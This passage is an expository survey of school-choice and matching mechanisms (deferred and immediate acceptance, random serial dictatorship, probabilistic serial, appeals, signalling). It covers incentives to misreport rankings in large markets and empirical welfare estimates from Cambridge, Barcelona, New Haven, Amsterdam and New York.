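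A market with two schools shows how much the planner can gain. Of 100 students, 60 prefer school A and 40 prefer B. Each school has 30 seats, and the planner wants as many students as possible to get their first choice. She could fill both schools with students who rank them first. Students who rank A first would then have a 1/2 chance of getting into A, and those who rank B first would have a 3/4 chance of getting into B. Students who prefer A would therefore lie if B were worth more than two thirds as much to them. If B is worth four fifths as much, the planner has to leave 3 of B's seats to students who rank it second so that lying doesn't help.

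| Mechanism | Students who get their first choice |
|---|---|
| DA, separate lotteries | 36 |
| DA, single lottery | 54 |
| Best design, second choice worth 4/5 of the first | 57 |
| Best design, second choice worth 2/3 of the first or less | 60 |

The planner can run the design in the third row by giving each student a single lottery number between 0 and 1. School A admits everyone whose number is at least 0.5. School B admits students who rank it first if their number is at least 0.325, and students who rank it second if their number is at least 0.45.

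This doesn't contradict Eguchi's theorem, because Echenique and Pereyra set a weaker condition for truthful ranking. A student who prefers A and has drawn 0.40 gets nothing if she ranks truthfully, but gets B if she ranks B first. Eguchi treats priorities as fixed, so ranking truthfully has to be best for her even then. Echenique and Pereyra only require it to be best on average, before she knows her number.

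They also rely on knowing students' utilities. If ranking truthfully had to be best no matter how close a student's second choice came to the first, lying could not raise a student's overall chance of a seat. Every student would then need the same 60% chance of getting into one of the schools, and at most 54 could get their first choice. DA with a single lottery already achieves this. So a district that doesn't know how strong its families' preferences are can't count on the extra gain.

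Echenique and Pereyra also drop Eguchi's two conditions. With more schools, their bonuses need not rise with a school's position on the list. DA can produce some assignments only if schools can also turn students away while seats are empty.

### Signals before interviews

American medical residency programmes collect information about how strongly applicants prefer them before the match. Applicants can send a limited number of signals to programmes, which use them to decide whom to interview. Ashlagi (2025) reports in *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* that family medicine allows 5 signals and orthopaedic surgery allows 30.

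The limit makes a signal informative, because sending one to a programme means not sending it to another. Signals don't enter the matching algorithm, which runs later on the rankings that both sides submit after the interviews. As with a target school, an applicant has to guess where a signal will help most, since a programme she loves may interview her anyway or have no interest in her.

### Appeals after the assignment

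In England, parents can appeal to an independent panel when a school turns their child down. For the 2024/25 school year, they lodged 37,289 appeals over secondary school places, and about 20% of those that reached a hearing succeeded. The panel must uphold an appeal if the child would have had a place had the admission rules been applied correctly. It may also uphold one if it decides that the family's case outweighs the harm of admitting another child. The school then takes an extra pupil, and nobody loses a place.

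Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026), in *School Choice with Appeals*, study what happens when families expect to be able to appeal. In their model, a student can appeal only to schools she ranked above the one she got. Under the strict rule, she wins if the school admitted someone with lower priority. This never happens under deferred acceptance (DA), so strict appeals change nothing and DA stays strategy-proof.

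Appeals can make it safe to rank honestly under IA. In the market of Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ben ends up at East under IA if he ranks honestly, although he has the highest priority at South. With appeals, he joins Ana at South without having to rank it first. Nobody can then gain by lying, since Ana and Cleo have their favourites and Cleo has higher priority than Ben at North.

Anyone who can gain by lying under IA with strict appeals could also gain by lying without appeals. If the lie gets her a school directly, it would do so without them too. If it gets her the school through an appeal, the school admitted someone with lower priority, and she could have got in by ranking it first. Even with strict appeals, a student can sometimes gain by ranking a school first to get in before a rival with higher priority who ranked it second.

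In the example, Ana and Cleo do better than under DA, and Ben does equally well. Cerrone and colleagues prove that with strict priorities, IA with strict appeals always has an equilibrium at least as good for everyone as truthful DA, but it may also have worse ones. The comparison also favours IA because successful appeals add seats. In the example, South takes two students although it has one seat, and East is left empty.

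They tested the idea with 1,022 participants at the University of Essex. Groups of seven competed for six seats at three schools, knowing everyone's preferences and priorities but not the lists the others submitted. One version used the strict rule, and another also gave all other appeals a 10% chance.

| Truthful rankings | No appeals | Strict appeals | Strict appeals plus 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
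| IA | 28% | 39% | 39% |
| DA | 29% | 32% | 33% |

The evidence for the rise under IA is stronger for the version with the 10% chance than for the strict rule, whose effect is no longer statistically significant when each session counts as a single observation. Strict appeals improved the average placement under IA by about 0.3 ranks. Roughly 60% of this gain appeared before the panel had decided any appeal, because people ranked the schools differently.

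The participants did not play IA well. When a false ranking changed the initial assignment, it hurt the person who submitted it about 60% of the time. Participants also failed to file about three in ten of the appeals that were certain to succeed and would have earned them more. Cerrone and colleagues cite evidence from England that disadvantaged and minority pupils are less likely to win a place at a top-choice school through an appeal.

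## Whether the conflicts fade in large markets

Max could gain by lying in a market of three people because his report moved the prices. In the version with 81 people, every lie made him worse off. The impossibility theorems cover small markets as well as large ones, so an organiser who assigns thousands of students might come close to combining properties that the theorems show are incompatible.

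### Strategy-proofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, define a weaker standard for large markets. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if the most a participant can gain on average by lying, without knowing the others' reports, shrinks towards zero as the market grows. This must hold whenever the others draw their reports independently from the same distribution and every report is possible.

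Under an envy-free mechanism, people can expect to gain little by lying about their rankings in a large market. Suppose Ana considers submitting Ben's ranking instead of her own. Because the mechanism is envy-free, she likes her own lottery at least as much as the one given to people who submit Ben's ranking. If she lies, she gets the lottery those people would get if there were one more of them, so she can gain only if one more person changes that lottery. If 10,000 others each independently submit Ben's ranking with probability 1/2, about 5,000 will do so, give or take 50. Adding one more changes the chance of any event that depends on that number by less than one percentage point.

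The probabilistic serial mechanism (PS) is envy-free and therefore passes. The pseudo-market also passes, because everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices. If a student can't affect the prices, a false report only makes the computer buy her a lottery chosen for preferences she doesn't have. Under PS, the time an object runs out works like a price.

Immediate acceptance (IA) fails however large the market is. In an example from Azevedo and Budish's *Supplementary Appendix to "Strategy-proofness in the Large"* (2017), schools A and B each have seats for one sixth of the students. Two thirds of the students prefer A, and the rest prefer B. Under IA, both schools fill in the first round. The table compares the chances with those under PS:

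| Ranked first | IA | PS |
|---|---|---|
| A | A 1/4 | A 1/4, B 1/12 |
| B | B 1/2 | B 1/3 |

A student who prefers A but values B more than half as much does better under IA by ranking B first. She needs to know which school will be easier to get into, but she doesn't need any influence over the market. Under PS, the same lie would swap a 1/4 chance of A and a 1/12 chance of B for a 1/3 chance of B, which never helps her.

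Harvard Business School's course draft also remains open to manipulation in large markets. Students submit rankings, then take turns receiving their highest-ranked available course, with the order reversing each round. If course A fills in the first round and course B still has seats in the second, a student who likes B best and A next gets only B by ranking honestly but gets both by listing A first.

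Azevedo and Budish extend their result to two-sided matching in which the people on each side belong to a fixed number of types. People care only about their partner's type and can't misreport their own, and a lottery breaks ties. Under these conditions, stable mechanisms are strategy-proof in the large for both sides, so the conflict that Roth proved in 1982 fades.

### Many seats at the same schools

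Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, proved that random serial dictatorship (RSD) and probabilistic serial (PS) give people nearly the same chances of getting each object when there are many copies of each. They assume that the list of object types is fixed, that the numbers of copies grow in proportion, and that the number of people with each ranking, divided by the number of copies, approaches a limit.

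RSD can be described as a process in time, which makes it easier to compare with PS. Each person draws a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and takes the best object remaining when they arrive. Under PS, everyone eats from time 0 to time 1. If 1,000 people currently like school A best among the remaining schools, they eat 10 seats' worth of A in the next hundredth of the time under PS. Under RSD, about 10 of them arrive in that time and take a seat each. Each school therefore runs out at about the same time under both mechanisms.

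In a small market, the time at which a school fills under RSD depends on who happens to arrive early. Sometimes A fills before B and sometimes B before A, so some people who prefer A get B while some who prefer B get A. Suppose there are q seats of each kind, 2q people who prefer A and 2q who prefer B. The first 2q people to arrive take all the seats. On average half of them prefer A, and any surplus on one side has to take the other kind of seat:

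| Seats of each kind | Chance of getting the less-liked seat under RSD | Under PS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0 |

The gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of seats, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many seats.

Che and Kojima prove that if random serial dictatorship (RSD) is ordinally inefficient in some market, it remains inefficient however many times that market is replicated. Manea similarly finds that RSD is almost never ordinally efficient in large markets, though this result does not measure the size of the inefficiency. In Pathak's New York comparison, students' chances under RSD and the probabilistic serial mechanism differed only slightly.

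The waste that Basteck and Ehlers measured also fades as the number of copies of each person and object grows. In their market of Rosa, Sam, Tess and Uma, RSD leaves object c unassigned with probability 1/6, while PS always assigns it. With many copies, RSD gives people almost the same chances as PS, so nearly every copy of c is assigned. Adding separate four-person markets, each with its own objects, would not reduce the waste per market.

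Kojima and Mihai Manea proved that if people's utilities come from a finite list, telling the truth is a dominant strategy under PS once there are enough copies of each object. The earlier example, in which one participant ranks a, b, c, another b, a, c and a third b, c, a, illustrates this. With q copies of every person and object, and a last choice worth 0, someone of the first type gains by putting b first only if she values b at more than 1 − 1/(4q) of her value for a. If she values a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, she gains from lying when there are one or two copies but not when there are three. If she values b at 9.9 instead, she gains with up to 24 copies.

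In this example, some people who value a and b almost equally could still gain at any market size, but only very little. Restricting utilities to a finite list excludes people arbitrarily close to indifference.

In the limit, these results remove the conflict in Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem. In a market with infinitely many people and copies, RSD and PS are the same mechanism, which is strategy-proof, ordinally efficient and fair to people with the same rankings. In *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives*, Liu and Pycia extend the convergence beyond these two mechanisms. They show that randomly assigning people to the roles in a Pareto-efficient rule without lotteries gives nearly ordinally efficient results in large markets, as long as no small group can substantially change what the others receive.

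### Many different schools

A market can also grow by adding new schools instead of more seats. Che and Tercieux (2018) show in *Payoff equivalence of efficient mechanisms in large matching markets* that the choice among Pareto-efficient mechanisms then hardly affects total utility.

In their model, each person's utility for a school depends on a common value, which is the same for everyone, and a personal value, drawn independently for each person and school. As the number of people and schools grows, every Pareto-efficient mechanism, including serial dictatorship in any order, gives nearly everyone a school whose personal value to them is close to the maximum. The order affects who gets the generally popular schools, but not the total or the overall spread of utilities.

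Suppose there are 1,000 schools with one seat each, and that only personal values matter, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Someone who chooses when 50 schools are left still has a 99.5% chance of finding one she values above 0.9. This argument covers a serial dictatorship whose order doesn't depend on preferences. Every Pareto-efficient assignment is the result of some serial dictatorship, but the order may depend on preferences, so Che and Tercieux use a theorem about random graphs. If many people got mediocre seats while many other seats remained, there would be a large group of people and a large group of seats with no excellent match between them. This is very unlikely when tastes are random.

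In simulations with 2,000 people, even the worst of 100 random orders achieved more than 98% of the highest possible total of personal values. Deferred acceptance (DA) did about three percentage points worse. Che and Tercieux also ran the mechanisms on New York's 2009–10 high school lists, assuming the lists were truthful. The efficient mechanisms gave about 37,600 to 38,100 students their first choice, compared with 35,200 under DA, but DA left fewer students without a place.

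DA's inefficiency doesn't always vanish as markets grow. In *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets*, Che and Tercieux find that when students' preferences are correlated, the standard mechanisms remain either inefficient or unstable even in the limit. They propose a variant of DA that is nearly efficient, stable and safe from manipulation in large markets.

The equivalence result assumes that, apart from personal tastes, everyone gains equally from a generally better school, which rules out the main problem with rankings. In an example from Che and Tercieux where this assumption fails, half of the people get 1 extra unit of utility from any top-tier school, while the other half don't care about the tier. Average utility is higher if those who care choose first, and the difference persists however large the market grows.

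The number of schools also has to keep growing, though it can grow much more slowly than the number of students. If there are only two schools and everyone prefers the same one, the total depends on whether the students who would gain most from it choose first.

### Copying the three students

The market of three students who all rank the schools a, b, c can also grow without limit, for example to 1,000 seats at each school, 2,000 students with utilities (4, 1, 0) and 1,000 with (3, 2, 0). RSD, PS and DA with a lottery all give every student a 1/3 chance at each school, for an expected utility of 5/3. If the 1,000 students with (3, 2, 0) get b and the others draw lots for a and c, every student's expected utility is 2. Both figures stay the same however many copies of the market there are.

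RSD is already strategy-proof and ordinally efficient in this three-student market, so a larger market would not improve either property. The loss comes from giving the same chances to students with identical rankings.

Size does help mechanisms that collect information about intensity:

| Mechanism | Is truth safe in a large market? | Expected utility of each student |
|---|---|---|
| RSD or DA with a lottery | Yes | 5/3 |
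| PS | Nearly | 5/3 |
| Pseudo-market, prices 2, 1 and 0 | Nearly | 2 |
| IA | No | About 2 |

In the pseudo-market, a student with values (3, 2, 0) who claimed (4, 1, 0) would get an even chance of a or c, worth 1.5 to her instead of 2. A student with values (4, 1, 0) who claimed (3, 2, 0) would get b, worth 1 to her instead of 2. Zhou's theorem still rules out a mechanism that is exactly strategy-proof, symmetric and ex ante efficient, but the pseudo-market comes close to all three in a large market.

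Under IA, students with (3, 2, 0) still have to lie by ranking b first, but this is less risky in a larger market. If each of thousands of students independently has a 1/3 chance of being this type, the share who rank b first is almost certain to be close to one third, so nearly all of them get into b.

### Thin segments and uncertain demand

The number of people who submit similar reports matters more than the total number in the market. A city with many students can still have few applicants to its specialist programmes. Suppose 10,000 other people each submit a particular ranking with the same probability. If that probability is 1/100, one more person submitting the ranking can change the chance of some events by about four percentage points, compared with less than one if it is 1/2.

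Che and Kojima give an example in which the market grows, but two object types stay at one copy each and four people want only those two. The four people's chances under RSD never converge to their chances under PS. Che and Kojima regard this as a minor problem for total welfare, since the four become a tiny share of the market, but it remains just as large for the four people. *Efficient and fair trading mechanisms for resource exchange in market design* (2020) adds that when people trade what they already own, someone with unusual preferences or scarce possessions may be able to manipulate the result.

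How large a market must be for the conflicts to fade is also hard to determine exactly. Mennle and Seuken calculated how close PS comes to strategy-proofness in markets of up to 16 people and four object types. The largest of these markets has more than 10²² possible sets of rankings, so exact calculations for a school district are infeasible.

Nguyen and colleagues object that strategy-proofness in the large limits how much each person can gain by lying but still allows everyone in any actual market to have a lie that would help them slightly. Their alternative, uniform strategy-proofness, requires that truth-telling be a dominant strategy for all participants at once, with a probability that approaches 1 as the market grows. Their mechanism achieves this by rounding the distribution of reports to a randomly placed grid and setting artificial prices from the rounded figures, so a lie can't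 affect prices unless it pushes the distribution past a grid line.

Suppose there are 100,000 students and the grid lines for the share submitting some ranking are one percentage point apart. One student can move the share by only a thousandth of a point, so the chance that it lies close enough to a line for a lie to matter is about 1 in 500. A coarser grid makes lying less useful, but the prices match actual demand less well. The mechanism is ordinally efficient only in the limit.

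Uncertainty about demand brings back an impossibility even in an infinite market. In Che and Kojima's example, there are two kinds of seat, a and b, and twice as many people as seats. Either 60% of people prefer a or 60% prefer b, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. Someone who prefers a can infer that a is probably more popular.

RSD and PS sometimes give her b, when a has run out. An alternative gives every seat to someone who ranks it first. Before people learn which seat is more popular, they all prefer their chances under the alternative, but it also tempts them to lie:

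| Person who prefers a | Chance of a | Chance of b |
|---|---|---|
| RSD or PS | 45% | 5% |
| Alternative, truthful | 50% | 0 |
| Alternative, claiming to prefer b | 0 | 54% |

If she values b almost as much as a, she does better under the alternative by claiming to prefer b, because b is probably easier to get. Che and Kojima prove that, with this kind of uncertainty, no mechanism that treats equals equally is both strategy-proof and ordinally efficient, even with infinitely many participants. The conflict disappears if everyone knows which seat is more popular, because PS is ordinally efficient for any known distribution of rankings.

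## What estimates from real school systems show

Immediate acceptance (IA) can do better than deferred acceptance (DA) because it lets families give up a chance at one school for a better chance at another, but this helps only if they choose sensibly. The result in a real city depends on how much families differ in the strength of their preferences and how well they judge their chances. Economists have estimated the effects in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Barcelona, New Haven and Amsterdam.

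### Reading a list as a choice among lotteries

A list submitted under IA may not be a true ranking, because families may put a safer school first. Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, instead treat each possible list as a lottery over schools, and assume that a family submits the list whose lottery it likes best. They work in two steps:

1. They redraw the other applicants' lists at random from the real ones 1,000 times and run the mechanism each time. This shows how likely each list is to lead to each school.
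2. They look for the utilities that would make the submitted list the family's best choice.

In Cambridge, students who didn't qualify for subsidised lunches had a 22% chance of getting into the Graham & Parks school if they ranked it first, and a 45% chance of getting into Haggerty if they ranked that first. Both schools were nearly always full after the first round. So a student who ranked Haggerty first valued Graham & Parks at most about twice as much as Haggerty, if we count getting neither as zero.

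One family's list gives only a rough bound on how strongly it prefers one school to another. Each extra mile of travel lowers utility by one unit, so a family that values one school 1.5 units above another would travel up to 1.5 miles further for it. Because families live at different distances from the same schools, researchers can see how far away a school must be before families stop choosing it.

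This method assumes that families didn't choose their homes because of tastes the researchers can't observe. Measuring everyone's utility in miles is also a convention for comparing people, and it gives more weight in the total to families that mind travelling less.

### When researchers assume that families know their chances

Agarwal and Somaini studied 2,128 children who applied for kindergarten places in Cambridge between 2004 and 2008. Families could list up to three programmes, and children had priority at the two schools nearest their home. The share of families ranking a school first dropped by about 6 percentage points just beyond the line where this priority ended. The drop was about 7 points at competitive schools and about 2 points at the others, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. Many families were therefore responding to the rules.

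If every family knew its true chances, 83% of students would get the school they listed first under immediate acceptance (IA), but only 72% would get their real favourite. The average student would still prefer IA to deferred acceptance (DA), by the equivalent of 0.078 miles (about 125 metres) of travel. About 52% of students would do better under IA and 17% under DA.

The advantage shrinks by more than half if families judge their chances by the previous year's results or don't know how their own priority affects those chances. If all families ranked truthfully, DA would be better by 0.065 miles.

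The result changes sign because the same lists then imply different preferences. About 87% of families filled all three lines. If those lists are truthful, families like many of the schools, and DA does well because it gives more students their third, fourth or fifth choice instead of leaving them unassigned. If families are strategic, those who put a long shot on the second or third line probably don't much mind being unassigned, so these extra placements do little for them. Being unassigned was usually temporary in Cambridge, where about 92% of these students later got a place at one of the city's schools.

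Barcelona's families had far more options. *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices* (Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell, 2020) studied 6,836 families with three-year-olds. Each family could list up to ten of 317 schools. There are more than 10²⁴ possible lists, so the researchers worked out each family's best list from the last line back to the first. This works because a line matters only if all the schools above it have rejected the child.

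One study assumed that some families knew their true admission chances and chose their rankings to get the best result, while the rest ranked schools truthfully. It estimated that 96% of families were in the first group. It also estimated that replacing immediate acceptance with deferred acceptance would leave the average family worse off by the equivalent of €1,020 in school fees, with about 33% of families losing and 12% gaining.

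The loss in utility is 5.4 in the model's units, compared with about 55 for having a school just over 500 metres away instead of just under. This small loss converts into a large sum of money because fees matter so little to many families.

Barcelona also provided a test of the model when it redrew its priority zones in 2007, less than a month before lists were due. The share of families whose first choice was a school in their zone only under the old map fell from 24% in 2006 to 12% in 2007. The model, fitted only to the 2006 data, predicted 15% for 2007. This is good evidence that families respond to their chances of admission, but it doesn't show that they estimate those chances accurately.

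### When researchers ask families what they believe

For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (2020), Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman interviewed the parents or guardians of 417 children in New Haven, Connecticut, who were about to start high school. The interviews took place in 2015, when the city used a rule that gave almost the same results as IA, and in 2017, when it used IA itself. They asked which school each family would choose if it could be sure of a place, and what chance of admission it would expect from various lists.

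To measure the strength of preferences, the researchers also asked families in 2017 whether they would prefer their second-favourite school for certain or a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of their favourite, with the neighbourhood school as the alternative. Among applicants who would take at least one of these gambles, 24% had put a school other than their favourite first on their real application, compared with 39% of those who would take none. As the theory of IA predicts, families with weaker preferences for their favourite were more willing to give up their chance at it.

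But their estimates of their chances were off by 37 percentage points on average, and they underestimated how much they would lose by ranking a school lower. Overall, 32% of applicants had not put their favourite first. Nearly half of those applicants had put a school first that was harder to get into than their favourite.

Kapor and colleagues then estimated the effect of switching to DA. Using the beliefs that families reported, they found that DA was better by the equivalent of 3.9 miles of travel per trip. When they instead assumed that families knew their chances, DA was worse by 1.8 miles.

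The second method assumes that families know their chances of admission. If a family avoids its favourite school because it wrongly believes it has no chance of getting in, the researcher will conclude that the family didn't want the school very much. Engineering & Science University High School came first on 22% of applications, although it was the favourite of only 11% of the families surveyed. The Cooperative Arts and Humanities school came first on 11% of applications and was the favourite of 19% of those families.

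If every family in New Haven knew its chances of admission, IA would be slightly better than DA. Correct beliefs would raise average welfare by 4.5 miles under the existing rules, while switching to DA would raise it by 3.9 miles. DA therefore achieves nearly 90% of the gain from perfect information without families having to learn their chances. Informing families is also hard, since those who had used the district's own information were no more accurate about their chances than other families.

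These results depend on survey interviews that took place after families knew their placements, which may have affected their answers. Only 72% of applicants correctly remembered which school they had listed first, but excluding the others didn't change the conclusion. Many people misreport under DA too, but DA kept its advantage under a wide range of assumptions about such mistakes.

In *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (2023), De Haan, Gautier and colleagues found a similar result in Amsterdam, which used the version of IA that lets rejected students skip full schools. They surveyed students, asking them to give each school points, with 100 for their favourite, instead of inferring the strength of their preferences from the lists. Average welfare was higher under DA because students made strategic mistakes under IA. The gain from switching to DA was more than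 90% of what students would have gained by playing IA optimally.

According to the 2015 version of the paper, only about 8% of students applied to a school other than their favourite. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from failing to avoid a crowded school. Other students were too cautious. *Schoolkeuze Voorgezet Onderwijs in Amsterdam* (2014), a Dutch report on the survey, describes students who expected a considerable risk of rejection at schools that turned out not to need a lottery. The simulations in that report cover only students on the pre-university track, 65% of whom had answered the survey.

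| City | Assumption about families under IA | Better on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Know their chances | IA | 0.078 miles |
| Cambridge | Don't know how their own priority matters | IA | 0.035 miles |
| Cambridge | Rely on last year's chances | IA | 0.032 miles (could be zero) |
| Cambridge | Rank truthfully | DA | 0.065 miles |
| Barcelona | 96% know their chances, the rest rank truthfully | IA | €1,020 |
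| New Haven | Know their chances | IA | 1.8 miles |
| New Haven | Hold the beliefs they reported | DA | 3.9 miles |
| Amsterdam | Make the choices they really made | DA | Over 90% of the gain from optimal play |

The distances in different cities aren't directly comparable, because the same difference in how much families like two schools translates into more miles where they mind travelling less. In New Haven, 3.9 miles was 27% of what the average family gained from the choice system compared with its neighbourhood school.

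### Who gains and who loses

The evidence on fairness is mixed. In New Haven, poorer families would gain more than others from a switch to deferred acceptance (DA). In Amsterdam, disadvantaged and lower-ability students would gain most.

In Cambridge, assuming families know their chances, most of IA's advantage goes to students who pay for their own lunch. They gain 0.107 miles on average, compared with 0.021 miles for those who qualify for subsidised lunches. Schools reserve seats for students with subsidised lunches, so these students face less competition and have less need to strategise.

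Agarwal and Somaini also estimated a version in which some families always rank truthfully and the others play optimally. About 36% of students were in the truthful group, and even they did slightly better under IA, by 0.024 miles on average. When strategic families avoid a popular school, truthful families have a better chance of getting in. But truthful families took more risk. Among students who paid for lunch, 17% of the truthful group went unassigned, compared with 6% of the strategic group.

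In Barcelona, a switch to DA would hurt the least educated families most. Parents who hadn't finished high school would lose 9.9 units of utility on average, and parents educated beyond high school would lose 2.1. The families who would gain from DA lived in zones with slightly better schools than the families who would lose did.

Barcelona's priorities explain part of DA's loss. DA would place 70% of children in their own zone, compared with 65% under IA and 58% under top trading cycles (TTC), which lets families trade their priorities. Calsamiglia and colleagues estimate that TTC would make the average family €460 better off than IA would. Since TTC also uses only rankings, DA's loss in Barcelona doesn't come only from ignoring how strongly families prefer one school to another.

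Observed outcomes in England point the same way as Barcelona's estimates. Camille Terrier, Parag Pathak and Kevin Ren compared areas that had to give up IA when the government banned it with areas that already used DA. After the ban, poorer children went to schools of lower measured quality, relative to better-off children. The researchers suggest that better-off parents had previously avoided the most competitive schools as too risky, and that DA made it safe for them to apply. This comparison needs no model of what families believe, but it measures the quality of the schools children attended, and families may care about other things.

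Theory also predicts that IA favours families with alternatives outside the system, because rejection is less risky for them. In Barcelona, children who didn't take up their assigned place were less likely than other children to have got into a school in the first round, which suggests that families with better alternatives took more risks. The pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show that these families took seats from others.

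In New Haven, students can attend a neighbourhood school, which has no limit on places, instead of one in the choice system. Families zoned for Wilbur Cross, the better-performing of the two neighbourhood high schools, valued the other schools less, by the equivalent of about ten miles of travel. A rejected applicant's loss therefore depends on where she lives as well as on her preferences.

### How much the choice of mechanism matters

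New York's reform had a much larger effect than the choice between IA and DA in Cambridge. Before 2004, students applied to five of more than 600 high school programmes. Some received several offers while others received none, and there were too few rounds to correct this. Most students still without a place were assigned to a school near their home.

Che and colleagues illustrate the problem with two schools that each have one seat and can make only one offer. Both prefer the same student, but each would rather enroll the other student than leave its seat empty. If the students are worth 3 and 2 to each school, and neither school knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each makes its offer to the stronger student 80% of the time. Both schools then make an offer to the same student 68% of the time, leaving one seat empty and one student without a place.

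Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Nikhil Agarwal and Parag Pathak estimated what New York gained by replacing this system with a coordinated one based on DA. On their scale, 0% is assigning every child to a neighbourhood school and 100% is the highest total utility possible. The new system reached about 80%, and the old one at most 35%. Coordination therefore added at least 45 points, and even the best possible assignment, based on full information about everyone's utilities, would add only about 20 more.

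This estimate treats the lists that students submitted under the new system as truthful, although some students may have left out schools where they expected to be rejected.

The other estimates suggest that further changes to the algorithm bring modest gains. Agarwal and Somaini point out that IA's advantage in Cambridge is about as large as the gain New York could get by removing the inefficiency that DA's tie-breaking causes. Eraslan and colleagues estimated a gain of about the same size from using intensities in Seattle.

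Most districts publish only totals, such as the number of applicants to each school, so outsiders can't make estimates like these. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trace, a tool that generates artificial student rankings to match those totals. It gives each district a typical ranking of schools, varies individual students' rankings around it, and runs the assignment under different rules.

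For New York, they found that requiring longer lists would leave fewer students without a place but lower the average quality of matches, with large differences between districts. For Chile, they compared the current system, in which each school holds its own lottery, with a single lottery, under which a student's outcome would depend more on her lottery number. The artificial lists led to the same broad conclusions as the real ones.

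Trace measures how high students are placed on their stated lists, but not how strong their preferences are. It also doesn't predict how families would change their lists under new rules, so it can't settle the comparison between IA and DA, which depends mainly on how well families would strategize.
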